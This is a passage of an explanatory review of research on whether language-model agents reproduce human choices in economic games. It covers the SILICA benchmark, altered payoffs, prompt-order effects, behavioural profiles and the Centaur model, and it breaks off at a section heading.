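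Two of the scientists behind the Barcelona experiment and two colleagues later tested whether a model that matches people on average also matches them individually. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) recreated another human experiment, in which hundreds of people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine open models and continued with a version of Llama 4, whose average came closest to people's. Each agent played many rounds, so they could calculate its cooperation rate.

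| Network | People, average | Llama 4, average | People, standard deviation | Llama 4, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, four neighbours each | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Uneven, 2 to 16 neighbours | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Grid, neighbours reshuffled every round | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven, neighbours reshuffled every round | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

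As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. But the agents varied far less than people did in three of the four conditions. The exception was the fixed uneven network, where agents with 2 neighbours were in a lastingly different situation from agents with 16. This difference may have created variety that the model itself lacked. Random temperatures did not make agents on the grid vary more, and short personas, such as being a student, did not change the results.

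Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced a fifth of the agents with programs that chose at random. On the fixed grid, this gave the closest match to the human distribution of cooperation rates, at a distance of 0.081. The distance would be 0.085 for a population of identical players who all cooperate at random with the human average probability, so the best simulation barely improved on one with no individual differences. The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. On the fixed grid, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated.

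These results are for a different model in a repeated game, so they don't show how varied Llama 3.1's answers were in the 121 games. Models may match people more easily in one-shot games. Shapira and colleagues compared how well instruction-tuned models and their untuned versions predicted human choices. The tuned models usually predicted better in one-shot games, but the untuned ones did better in 213 of 235 comparisons in games with several rounds. Llama 3.1 8B matched people less well in Gao and Raffo's repeated game. When partners supposedly changed, it cooperated more, while people cooperated less.

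### Predictions for 320 new games

Cera Palatsi and colleagues then let S and T each range from 0 to 20, which gives 441 games, 320 of them new. Llama kept cooperating at a high rate almost everywhere that S was at least T. It cooperated clearly less where S was below T and T was above 10. When S and T were both below 5, the boundary between high and low cooperation blurred, and Llama's choices looked close to random.

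The researchers suggest that payoffs near zero make the game's structure harder for the model to recognize. Another possible explanation is that the simple comparison of outcomes stops working there, because the worst result of cooperating can be lower than the best result of defecting. With S = 4 and T = 1, for example, cooperating earns 10 or 4 and defecting earns 1 or 5. This can't be the full explanation, since the ranges also overlap when S and T are both above 10, and Llama still cooperated there if S was at least T.

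The forecasts also differ for the game with S = 4 and T = 1. The researchers' equilibrium calculation, which starts with half of a population cooperating and lets the choice with the higher payoff spread, predicts that everyone will cooperate. Under the five human rules as listed, 73 percent would cooperate, made up of the optimists, the envious, the trustful and half of the undefined. The figure rises to 94 percent if pessimists pick the choice with the better worst outcome, because the lowest payoff here is 4 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Llama's choices in that corner follow no clear pattern.

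The researchers preregistered the design for a human experiment on the new games so that nobody could adjust the test to fit the results. The experiment is meant to test whether Llama or the Nash equilibrium predicts people's choices better. The equilibrium is a fairly weak baseline, because people had already departed from it in the original games. The five rules would be a stronger baseline. They come from the same human data and need no language model, so if they predicted choices in the new games as well as Llama did, the simulation would have added little.

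As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a human test of these games. There is plenty of other human data on one-shot games. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) reports more than 90,000 decisions in the 2,416 games that Shapira and colleagues later used. That experiment did not follow the preregistered design, so its data can't show whether Llama's predictions are right.

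## Twelve models tested against human results and altered payoffs

Llama 3.1 8B resembled people across the 121 games, but it could have learned a rule from the published results. Researchers need games in which remembering a human result and responding to the situation lead to different choices, so that they can tell which a model is doing. Bin Tareaf built a set of such games, called SILICA, and reported results for 12 open models in August 2026. The study also compares the models with people in the ordinary versions of the games and tests whether changing the prompt affects how the models play.

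### The games and the margins

In every SILICA game, copies of one model play each other.

| Game | Set-up | Main human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Two agents, ten rounds, payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 | Cooperation rate between 0.20 and 0.50 |
| Public goods | Four agents, ten rounds, 20 points each per round, 0.4 back per point | 0.50 of the endowment in round 1, 0.15 in round 10 |
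| Bargaining | Single-round ultimatum, dictator and trust games | Average offers, gifts and returns |
| 11–20 game | Single round | The choices of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 players |
| Naming game | 24 agents meet in random pairs and each proposes one of ten names | The group always settles on one name |

Bin Tareaf decided in advance how close a model's average had to be to the human figure to count as a match, and posted the plan online about three hours before the first run. The margin was 0.05 for ultimatum offers and dictator gifts, 0.07 for the trust game and 0.10 for public goods contributions. A model matches only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for its difference from the human figure lies inside the margin. This is stricter than counting any statistically non-significant difference as a match, because a study with few runs can easily fail to detect a large difference.

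Most models played the ordinary version of each repeated game 30 times and each changed version 10 times. Each run of a single-round game consisted of 50 games. The total was 9,115 runs, plus 150 runs of simple programs for comparison.

### Close to people in the first round only

The table shows averages as fractions of the endowment, of all decisions or of the sum to divide. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs, and an asterisk marks a match.

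| Player | Public goods, round 1 | Public goods, round 10 | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rate | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.15 ± 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.50 ± 0.00* | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.57 ± 0.02* | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.40* |
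| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.40 ± 0.00* | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.50 ± 0.00* | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 ± 0.04* | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.53 ± 0.05* | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 ± 0.08* | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 ± 0.10* | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| R1-Distill 7B | too few runs | too few runs | 0.73 | 0.20 |

Eight of the eleven models with enough data match people in the first round of the public goods game, but none does in the last. No model gives the same share as people do in the dictator game, and only one makes offers similar in size to people's in the ultimatum game.

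Some of the models that matched human averages behaved very unlike people. Qwen3 14B and Qwen1.5 7B contributed exactly half in every run, and Qwen2.5 7B contributed exactly 40 percent. Because these results didn't vary across runs, every agent almost certainly gave the same amount every time, whereas individual averages in the Zurich experiment ranged from 0 to all 20 tokens. Qwen2.5 14B, the only model that matched people in the ultimatum game, also offered 40 percent in every run. SILICA's matching test can't detect this lack of variation because it compares only averages.

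The number of matches also depends on the benchmark. If Bin Tareaf had used the Zurich first-round average of 0.40 instead of 0.50, with the same margin, only Qwen2.5 7B would be well within the margin. The two models that always give half would be exactly at its limit.

No model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma falls in the human range. Ten models cooperate in at least 73 percent of decisions, and the other two in 7 percent or less. A model can easily reach a high rate when it plays itself, because two copies of a conditional cooperator that starts by cooperating will cooperate in every round. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how the models would treat someone who defects.

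Qwen3 32B came closest to matching a full distribution of human answers, in the 11–20 game. Bin Tareaf measured how far the model's answers would have to move to match people's and reported a distance of 0.062, which works out to about half a shekel per answer. Among the Qwen3 models, this distance falls steadily as size increases, from 0.637 for the smallest. But Qwen3 32B's contributions in the first public goods round are the furthest below people's, so matching people in one game doesn't imply matching them in another.

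### Contributions that don't fall

Seven of the eleven models contributed more in the last public goods round than in the first, and three contributed the same. Only Qwen3 32B's contributions fell, from 0.15, roughly where people end up, to zero, so its curve is also quite unlike the human one.

A simple conditional-cooperation program did much better, with contributions falling from 0.48 to 0.07. It uses no economics, only a rule to give slightly less than the others. A second program, which repeats choices that earned good payoffs, reduced its contributions by only 0.03, but it cooperated in 42 percent of prisoner's dilemma decisions, within the range that every language model missed.

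The models may be responding to each other even though their contributions keep rising. Llama's rose from 0.55 to 0.97 in ten rounds, as they would if every agent gave about 6.5 percent more than the group's average in the previous round. That would be conditional cooperation with a generous bias instead of the self-serving bias found in people.

Teo's Qwen 2.5 models also did not show the human decline under any combination of settings. The prisoner's dilemma results are slightly closer to the human pattern, with cooperation falling in three of the twelve SILICA models.

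### Punishment that lowers contributions

In some runs, agents could spend 1 point to take 3 away from another agent after seeing what everyone had contributed. Among people, the option to punish raises contributions. In SILICA, it significantly lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, by as much as 0.53 of the endowment.

Contributions fell further among models that spent more on punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.84. Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 8B never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change. Bin Tareaf concludes that groups of agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people.

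The comparison with people is a little unfair because several models had little room to contribute more. Without punishment, Llama and Gemma already contributed nearly everything in the last round, while people contribute about 0.15. This explains why punishment didn't raise these models' contributions, but not why it lowered any model's.

Teo's records of whom the agents punished suggest one reason for the drop. The last column below shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. The other columns are in tokens, out of 20.

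| Player | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Three of the models punished generous agents more than stingy ones, which makes contributing less a sensible response. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model's contributions fell the most even though its punishment was unrelated to contributions, and the 32B model punished low contributors without getting them to contribute more.

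Some people also punish generous group members, often in revenge for being punished. Teo found no sign of revenge in the models. Punishment received in one round hardly correlated with punishment given in the next, and two of the three models that targeted generous agents already did so in the first round, before anyone had a reason to retaliate. Teo warns that the targeting results changed a good deal with the wording of the prompt, and that the software counted unreadable answers as no punishment.

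SILICA and Teo's experiments let agents punish but not reward. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues allowed both, the models mostly rewarded, so contributions may have dropped partly because agents used punishment when they had no way to reward.

### Changing the order of two options

SILICA also tests how much the models' play depends on the prompt. Some of Bin Tareaf's changes affect only the prompt's form, such as putting the persona in a table or listing the two actions in the opposite order. Others change its content, such as making the persona selfish or asking for step-by-step reasoning.

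Changes in content had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons, and changes in form did in 8 of 71. Most of the content effects are not a concern, because changes such as a selfish persona should affect how a model plays, but the eight effects of form are harder to justify.

The largest of these in the prisoner's dilemma came from swapping the order of the two actions, which lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3 14B and 40 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3 14B's cooperation rate fell from 0.85 to about 0.27, which is inside the human range. A researcher who happened to list the actions in that order could have reported that the model cooperates about as often as people do.

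The format of the persona mattered too. Putting it in a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5 7B's public goods contributions by 21 percent of the endowment. In the naming game, Phi-3 settled on a shared name in 90 percent of ordinary runs but never did so when the persona was in a table.

Telling Qwen3 8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation rate by 99 points, more than most of the drops Li and Shirado found with reasoning models. Bin Tareaf counts the added instruction as a change of content, but a researcher might well add it to improve the answers without expecting it to change the result.

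*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) separates the effect of an option's label from that of its position. Models favoured the action called A even when B was listed first, so randomising the order alone would not have removed the bias. Asking the models to state their beliefs about the opponent's strategy removed most of it.

Newer models seem less sensitive to the order of options, though not immune. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on realistic stories about risks from AI, each built around a simple game. In games where both players win by choosing the same option, the models did well partly because they tended to pick whichever option came first. Shuffling the options lowered their success rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

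The description of the game had a larger effect on some of these models. When numerical payoffs were added to the stories, the GPT-5 models and several others made the socially best choice 15 to 30 percentage points less often in the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o hardly changed. Given only the payoffs and no story, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91 percent of the time.

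An overlooked detail of this kind at first misled Bin Tareaf into concluding that agents in the naming game were retrieving a convention without negotiating one. Six models agreed on a name within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which SILICA could detect agreement. In the five cases with full records, the agents matched in each of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list.

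But every agent had seen the same list in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, all five models took longer, between 75 and 129 interactions, but their agents still settled on a common name. The agents shared a preference for a particular name, but they needed to negotiate to agree on it, which the common order had hidden. Another model, Qwen2.5 7B, became much slower and reached agreement in only two of three runs.

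### A responder who earns 40 by refusing

SILICA's altered version of the ultimatum game changes only what a responder gets for refusing an offer, from nothing to 40 of the 100 points. A responder who wants to earn as much as possible should then refuse an offer of 37 and accept 45, while one who applies the threshold familiar from experiments with people, about a third of the total, should accept both.

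Bin Tareaf's first attempt mostly failed because the same model made the offers and answered them. A model that remembers and a model that calculates would answer differently only for offers between about 30 and 40, and seven of the nine models examined never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore replaced the proposer with a fixed list of nine offers, each presented 20 times.

| Offer | Refusing pays | Most profitable choice | Choice under the human threshold |
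|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 25 or 30 | 40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 33 or 37 | 40 | Refuse | Accept |
| 40 | 40 | Either | Accept |
| 45 or 50 | 40 | Accept | Accept |

The two rules lead to different choices for only two of the nine offers. A model that always used the human threshold would make a profitable choice for the other seven, or 78 percent. SILICA's general rule counts a model as following the payoffs if at least 70 percent of its choices are profitable, so it would misclassify this model. Bin Tareaf avoids the problem by looking at where each model switches from refusing to accepting.

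| What happened to the threshold when refusing paid 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| It was where the payoffs require | R1-Distill |
| It rose | Qwen3 14B (from 25 to 33), Qwen2.5 7B (from 33 to 40) |
| It fell | Qwen2.5 14B (from 33 to 10), Mistral 7B (from 50 to 45) |
| It appeared for the first time, at 30 | Qwen3 32B |
| It did not move | Qwen3 4B, Qwen1.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| The model had none | Qwen3 8B, Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B |

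R1-Distill, the only model in the study with special training in reasoning, refused offers from 10 to 37 more than 95 percent of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when refusing would have given it 40.

An average refusal rate would hide these differences. Gemma and Qwen1.5 refused nearly every offer in the ordinary game, where accepting always pays. If they did the same in the altered game, they would correctly refuse offers of 33 and 37, but they would also refuse 45 and 50, which a player who had calculated the right answer would accept.

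Bin Tareaf describes Qwen2.5 7B's threshold of 40 as having moved only partway, but the model may have done better than that suggests. For Qwen3 32B, the threshold is the highest offer the model refuses. If the same is true for Qwen2.5 7B, the model loses nothing, because accepting 40 and refusing it pay the same. The published thresholds don't show how consistently it refused.

### Whether Qwen3 32B remembered the human threshold

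Qwen3 32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points respectively. Bin Tareaf calls this the clearest case of a memorised boundary, because the model's new threshold was near the human value rather than the one implied by the payoffs.

The mistake is small. Over one pass through the nine offers, the most profitable choices earn 375 points, Qwen3 32B's choices earn 365, and accepting every offer earns 290. The model therefore responded to most of the change in payoffs, and the argument that it relied on memory depends on two offers.

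Mild generosity could produce the same threshold. Suppose the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal, and the responder values each of the proposer's points at 12 percent of one of its own points. Accepting 33 is then worth 33 + 0.12 × 67, or about 41, which is more than the 40 it gets for refusing. Accepting 30 is worth 30 + 0.12 × 70, or about 38, which is less. Any weight between roughly 10 and 14 percent gives the same result. This calculation is not in the paper.

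Changing the payment for refusing would distinguish the two explanations. If refusing paid 60, a memorised threshold would stay near 30, while this mildly generous player would refuse offers up to about 54. A second altered payoff would also show whether R1-Distill's threshold changes with the incentive or just happens to be correct at 40.

People playing ultimatum games of this kind don't simply accept any offer that beats the payment for refusing. In *Asymmetric outside options in ultimatum bargaining*, Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2017) found that responders gradually demanded more as that payment rose. Theories of pure self-interest predicted their behaviour poorly. The players seemed to follow ideas of a fair share, which they applied inconsistently and in their own favour.

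In *Outside Options and Social Comparison in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Knez and Camerer, 1995), proposers divided $10 with responders who got $2 or $4 if they refused. The $4 payment is the same share of the total as SILICA's 40 points. Responders refused about half of the offers, more than in similar experiments, and the refusal rate didn't fall over five trials. Knez and Camerer suggest that proposers and responders had different views of which amount they were dividing.

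R1-Distill's clean switch at 40 is therefore good evidence that it responded to the payoffs, but people do not play that way. Bin Tareaf also says that R1-Distill is no closer to human behaviour than the other models.

### Defecting in the last round for no reason

SILICA also alters the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, which removes any reason to defect, even in the last round. Qwen3 32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of last rounds. Three of the ten models with enough data showed this kind of last-round rise in defection.

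People defect more in the last round of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and Qwen3 32B sometimes did the same even when the reason for doing so no longer applied. This is stronger evidence of a learned script than the ultimatum threshold, because neither selfishness nor generosity explains it.

Groups of agents running Qwen3 235B, a much larger model from the same family, did something similar in the shared-risk game that Huynh and colleagues used. They usually paid 2 units each per round for nine rounds and then almost nothing in the tenth. They reached the target in only 2 percent of games, although one more round of the same payments would have been enough every time. The agents skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so they seem to have been reacting to the round number.

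One such agent could make a group miss the target. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached it, but five copies with one Qwen3 235B agent did so in only 11 of 30 games. This behavior also depended on the prompt. When the researchers deleted two hints about splitting the cost equally, Qwen3 235B paid almost twice as much and its groups reached the target.

### Small open models and the strongest current ones

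SILICA's largest model has 32 billion parameters, and all twelve had to run on one consumer graphics card. Four ran in compressed form, with their internal numbers stored less precisely. Compression probably matters little for most of the results, since Teo found no overall effect on public goods play. But it can change how a particular model plays. Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, guessed about 45 in the beauty contest with mild compression and about 1 with strong compression.

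A more serious limit is that Bin Tareaf switched off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning. The conclusion that reasoning helps a model follow altered payoffs therefore depends only on R1-Distill, a small model that was trained to imitate a larger reasoning model and completed only part of the study. Running Qwen3 32B on the same nine offers with reasoning on and off would be a much better comparison. Bin Tareaf also worked alone, but published the code, data and transcripts so others can check them.

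Huynh and colleagues' experiment comes closest to an altered-payoff test of newer commercial models. Besides varying the risk, they placed each model with five programs that always paid the maximum or always paid nothing. After a few rounds, further payments could no longer affect the outcome. From then on, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna paid about 1 unit or less, while Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 paid between 8 and 16. The first three can evidently stop paying when it is pointless, even though most of them don't respond to the level of risk.

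The same three models were also stable when the researchers removed the hints or rephrased the prompt. Their average payments stayed between 19.8 and 21.7 units, whereas Grok's ranged from 20.6 to 40. These are smaller production models, not their developers' strongest.

The missing decline may not extend to larger models. In Affonso's tests of nine of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both cooperated much less at the end of a game than at the start. But because of the cost, each model played each game with each partner only once, and the partners were fixed programs, some of which defected. The two models may have cooperated less in response to those programs, and the results don't show what a group of copies would do.

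*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the strongest current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on newly generated card games with betting, so that no model could have memorised the solutions. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average winnings, but its lead over the next few models was too small to be certain. In 27 games whose equilibrium the researchers could calculate, the leading models earned about as much as perfect equilibrium play would, while weaker models lost to it.

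Strong models can therefore work out which choices bring better payoffs in a game they have never seen. But in these games one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate, and the researchers had no human players for comparison. A new game also has no famous human result that could mislead a model. SILICA's altered ultimatum game does have one, but nobody appears to have published a test of it on models as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

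## Teaching models from records of human play

Most of the models in the earlier experiments relied only on their general training. Researchers can also give a model records of human play, either by summarising them in the prompt or by training the model further on them. With either method, a model can reproduce the data it was given, as GPT-4o did in the 11–20 game after training on the human answers. Predicting what people do after the rules change is harder and more useful.

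### Descriptions that carry over to a new game

Manning and Horton illustrate the difficulty with a dictator game in which people give between $6 and $9 out of $20. A model told to pick a random number from 6 to 9 would match them, but the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. A model told that it is "self-interested but fair" might also give $6 to $9, and it could apply the same description to the smaller sum. Testing both models against a held-out group of players wouldn't reveal the difference, because all the players played the $20 game.

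Manning and Horton therefore base their descriptions on a theory of what drives people's choices, fit them to one game and test them on another. One example is the mixture of shallow and deep reasoners that matched Arad and Rubinstein's students.

They also tested that mixture on four new games, in which newly recruited people chose numbers from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7. The mixture reduced GPT-4o's prediction error by 53 to 73 percent. Descriptions unrelated to the theory, such as historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types, often did no better than plain GPT-4o.

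The four games could have been a lucky selection, so Manning and Horton defined 883,320 games by combining different number ranges, bonuses and payment rules. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. In the average game, the mixture assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that plain GPT-4o did. For example, if GPT-4o assigned a choice 10 percent, the mixture would assign it about 15 percent. The mixture also outperformed the Nash equilibrium by a factor of 1.38 and a standard theory of players who reason to different depths by a factor of 1.48.

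These descriptions differ in how far ahead the player thinks, not in how much the player cares about others. In an appendix, Manning and Horton apply a version of the method to games about dividing money, where concern for others matters. They again report much smaller errors, but these games are not repeated social dilemmas.

### From a person's record to a profile

In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues build behavioural profiles for three families of games. These profiles are short descriptions of people based on their recorded choices. The researchers use the human data, rather than one theory, to choose which facts about a person to include.

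| Game family | What people do | Used to build and select profiles | Used to test them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute over repeated rounds, in some games with chat, rewards or punishment | 366 games | 250 games in 40 new designs |
| Bargaining | Trade chips in groups of three without knowing what the chips are worth to the others | 96 games with two or three kinds of chip | 48 games with four kinds |
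| 11–20 | Request a number under varying ranges and bonus rules | 596 designs | 884 new designs |

The 11–20 data come from Manning and Horton's large experiment. In every family, the people in the test games were different from those whose records went into the profiles.

The researchers first listed features that earlier studies suggested might matter: 30 for public goods, 20 for bargaining and 7 for the 11–20 games. A language model then read each person's record and rated the features from 0 to 10. It had to cite evidence for each rating and leave out any feature that the record didn't support.

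In one 11–20 variant, for example, players could request 1 to 6 points, and both got an extra point if their requests differed by more than one. The model rated one person who requested 6 at 9 out of 10 for sensitivity to payoffs, because 6 guaranteed the most points. It did not rate this person's depth of reasoning, since shallow and deep reasoners could both have requested 6. GPT-5-mini then received the rating and the evidence and played as this person in a game with requests from 17 to 23 and a different bonus.

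Na and colleagues selected features by running the same simulated games with the same sampled people, showing GPT-5-mini a different feature each time. They started the profile with the feature that brought the results closest to people's, then tried adding others, keeping an addition only if it reduced the error in every comparison. The process stopped at two features in all three families. They used only the first set of games for this selection and finished it before testing on new designs.

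### One feature against a full profile

The main score compares the spread of simulated results with the spread of human results. In public goods games, the result is how much a group earned relative to what it would have earned with full contribution and with no contribution. A score of 100 means the simulation was as close to the human results as another sample of people would be. A score of 0 means it was only as close as an uninformed guess, such as random moves. The last column gives the reduction in error, calculated from the published distances.

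| Game family | Winning feature | No profile | Winning feature only | Full profile | Error reduction from the winning feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Giving less after others free-ride or cause conflict | −1.0 | 65.5 | 62.5 | 43% |
| Bargaining | Offering larger packages of chips | 40.5 | 77.5 | 53.1 | 52% |
| 11–20 | Sensitivity to payoffs | 12.2 | 73.5 | 70.8 | 60% |

Without a profile, GPT-5-mini's public goods groups matched human groups no better than a guess that every group earns halfway between the two extremes. The profile feature that helped most is close to conditional cooperation, the habit that explains why contributions fall in groups of people. General-purpose personas built from survey answers or invented biographies helped much less, and their best score in public goods was 18.6.

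The full profile did clearly worse than the single feature in bargaining, while the difference in the other two families of games was too small to be certain. Na and colleagues suggest that extra features may repeat or contradict each other. A single feature also provides more information than one rating, because the evidence listed with it can include several of the person's moves. Some features are also close substitutes for each other. In the new public goods games, four other features, including how much a person usually contributed, reduced the error in group earnings slightly more than the selected feature did.

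An accurate description could also make the simulation worse. Telling GPT-5-mini how readily someone made promises about future contributions increased the error in both the original and the new public goods games.

The features that worked best also changed when GPT-5.1 wrote the profiles or played the games, so they show what helps a particular model more than what matters most in people. A single feature isn't always enough. In a separate bargaining test, where the learning and test data both mixed games with two, three and four kinds of chip, the full profile scored 81.0 and the best single feature scored 67.8.

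### How far the improvement carries over

Features that were useful in the original games were generally useful in new designs of the same games. The rank correlation between a feature's usefulness in the original and new designs was 0.88 in public goods games, 0.77 in bargaining games and 0.89 in the 11–20 games. The models are unlikely to have memorized the results, because the three experiments became public after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs.

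The new rules were still fairly close to the old ones. For each public goods game, the researchers used only profiles from games with the same combination of chat, rewards and punishment, and for each 11–20 game, only profiles from games with the same type of bonus rule. The results therefore don't show whether profiles from groups without punishment would predict what happens when punishment becomes available.

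When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the simulation's score without a profile rose from 12.2 to 57.2 in the 11–20 games and from 40.5 to 91.6 in bargaining, though some of the bargaining runs were unusable. In public goods, the social dilemma, the stronger model's own play was no closer to people's, and its score stayed below zero, at −9.3. A one-feature profile raised that score to 58.6, so the model still needed human data in this game.

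The 11–20 result is also weak because its score pools requests from many designs with the same type of bonus rule, so a simulation could get the overall spread right while giving the wrong requests in each design. When the researchers compared requests design by design, the average distance from people's choices rose from 0.27 without a profile to 0.32 with the winning feature, where 1 is the full permitted range.

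That comparison is biased against variety, however, because it measures the distance between one simulated request and all the human requests. Suppose people's requests are spread evenly over the range. A program that always requests the midpoint would have an average distance of 0.25, while one that perfectly imitates a randomly chosen person would have 0.33. This calculation is not in the paper. The design-by-design figures therefore don't prove that profiles make GPT-5-mini respond worse to new rules, nor does the pooled score prove that they help. Each design also had only about three people, so there are few human choices to check against.

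### Profiles from another kind of game

Na and colleagues also used profiles from one family of games to simulate play in another. Public goods and bargaining profiles both improved predictions in the 11–20 games. The bargaining profile also raised the score in public goods games, but the gain could have been due to chance. Neither the public goods profile nor the 11–20 profile clearly helped or hurt predictions in bargaining games.

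The 11–20 profile made public goods predictions much worse, with a score of −68.0. The published distances imply an error about 43 percent larger than with no profile. Na and colleagues point out that a single request reveals little about a person. The feature itself may be another reason. A player described in the prompt as very sensitive to payoffs has an obvious reason to keep the money in a public goods game, but sensitivity to payoffs in the 11–20 game doesn't show whether the player would exploit a group.

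Every profile borrowed from another family did worse than one from the same family. To simulate a new social dilemma, a researcher therefore needs records of human play in a fairly similar one, and should check the profile against human data before relying on it.

### Centaur and ten million human choices

Fine-tuning trains the model itself on human data. The largest attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues made from Llama 3.1 70B and described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They converted 160 psychology experiments into a text collection called Psych-101, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They then trained the model to predict each choice from everything the participant had seen and done before it. Most of the experiments concern learning and individual decisions, and the researchers listed economic games among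 the areas they still wanted to add.

Binz and colleagues report average log-probabilities, which the table converts into the typical probability, in percent, that each model gave to the choice a person made. The specialised models are psychological theories written as equations for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64 | 56 | 57 |
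| A familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships | 60 | 53 | 54 |
| A choice among three options, when training had included two or more than three | 66 | 54 | 38 |
| Logical reasoning, which the researchers had left out of the training data | 19 | 15 | none |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments where the researchers compared them. It still outperformed Llama when the story, task structure or subject was new. Binz and colleagues report that it also predicted behaviour well in six other kinds of experiment outside the training data, including economic games.

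### Predicting the next choice and playing a whole game

The scores in the table measure how well the model predicts a person's next choice from that person's actual choices so far, so a wrong prediction doesn't carry over into the next one. In free play, which Binz and colleagues call open-loop simulation, the model's own choices become its history, so an early mistake can affect every later choice.

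The two tests can give very different results for the same program. In the Zurich public goods experiment, the line fitted to people's contributions starts at about 7.7 tokens and falls by roughly 0.6 tokens per round. A program that predicts each round will repeat the one before would miss each point on the line by only about 0.6 tokens. But if the same program started at 7.7 tokens and played by itself, it would contribute 7.7 in every round, with no decline.

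Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, make the same argument with a program that usually repeats its last choice. They then test Centaur both ways on three tasks.

| Task | Next-choice prediction | Free play |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options whose chances of a reward swap halfway | Better than Llama | Switched only weakly to the better option, and in some runs not at all |
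| Choosing between two options with either one or six choices to make | About as good as a specialised model | Did not explore more when it had more choices left, as people do |
| Sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning | Worse than a specialised model | Made many more errors than people |

Centaur had trained on the second task and on a task similar to the first, so unfamiliarity can't explain those failures. In the first task, plain Llama predicted choices less accurately than Centaur but switched more convincingly when it played freely. That result is less direct than the others because the comparison data came from a simple learning program, not people.

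Before this criticism, Binz and colleagues had run their own free-play tests, with results more favourable to Centaur. On the second task in the table, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. But average earnings can match even if choices change in the wrong way as the end approaches, and Namazova and colleagues checked for those changes. Binz and colleagues also counted any difference of up to 3 points as a match, which is slightly more than the standard deviation among people, 2.9.

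In another free-play test, Centaur reproduced the range of human strategies, from planning ahead to mainly repeating whatever was rewarded. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that result, though it criticises broader claims about the model. Free play can be humanlike in one task and not in another, and good next-choice prediction doesn't show in which tasks it will be. None of these free-play tests was a social dilemma, where a player's mistakes would also affect what the other players do.

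### Whether Centaur uses the rules

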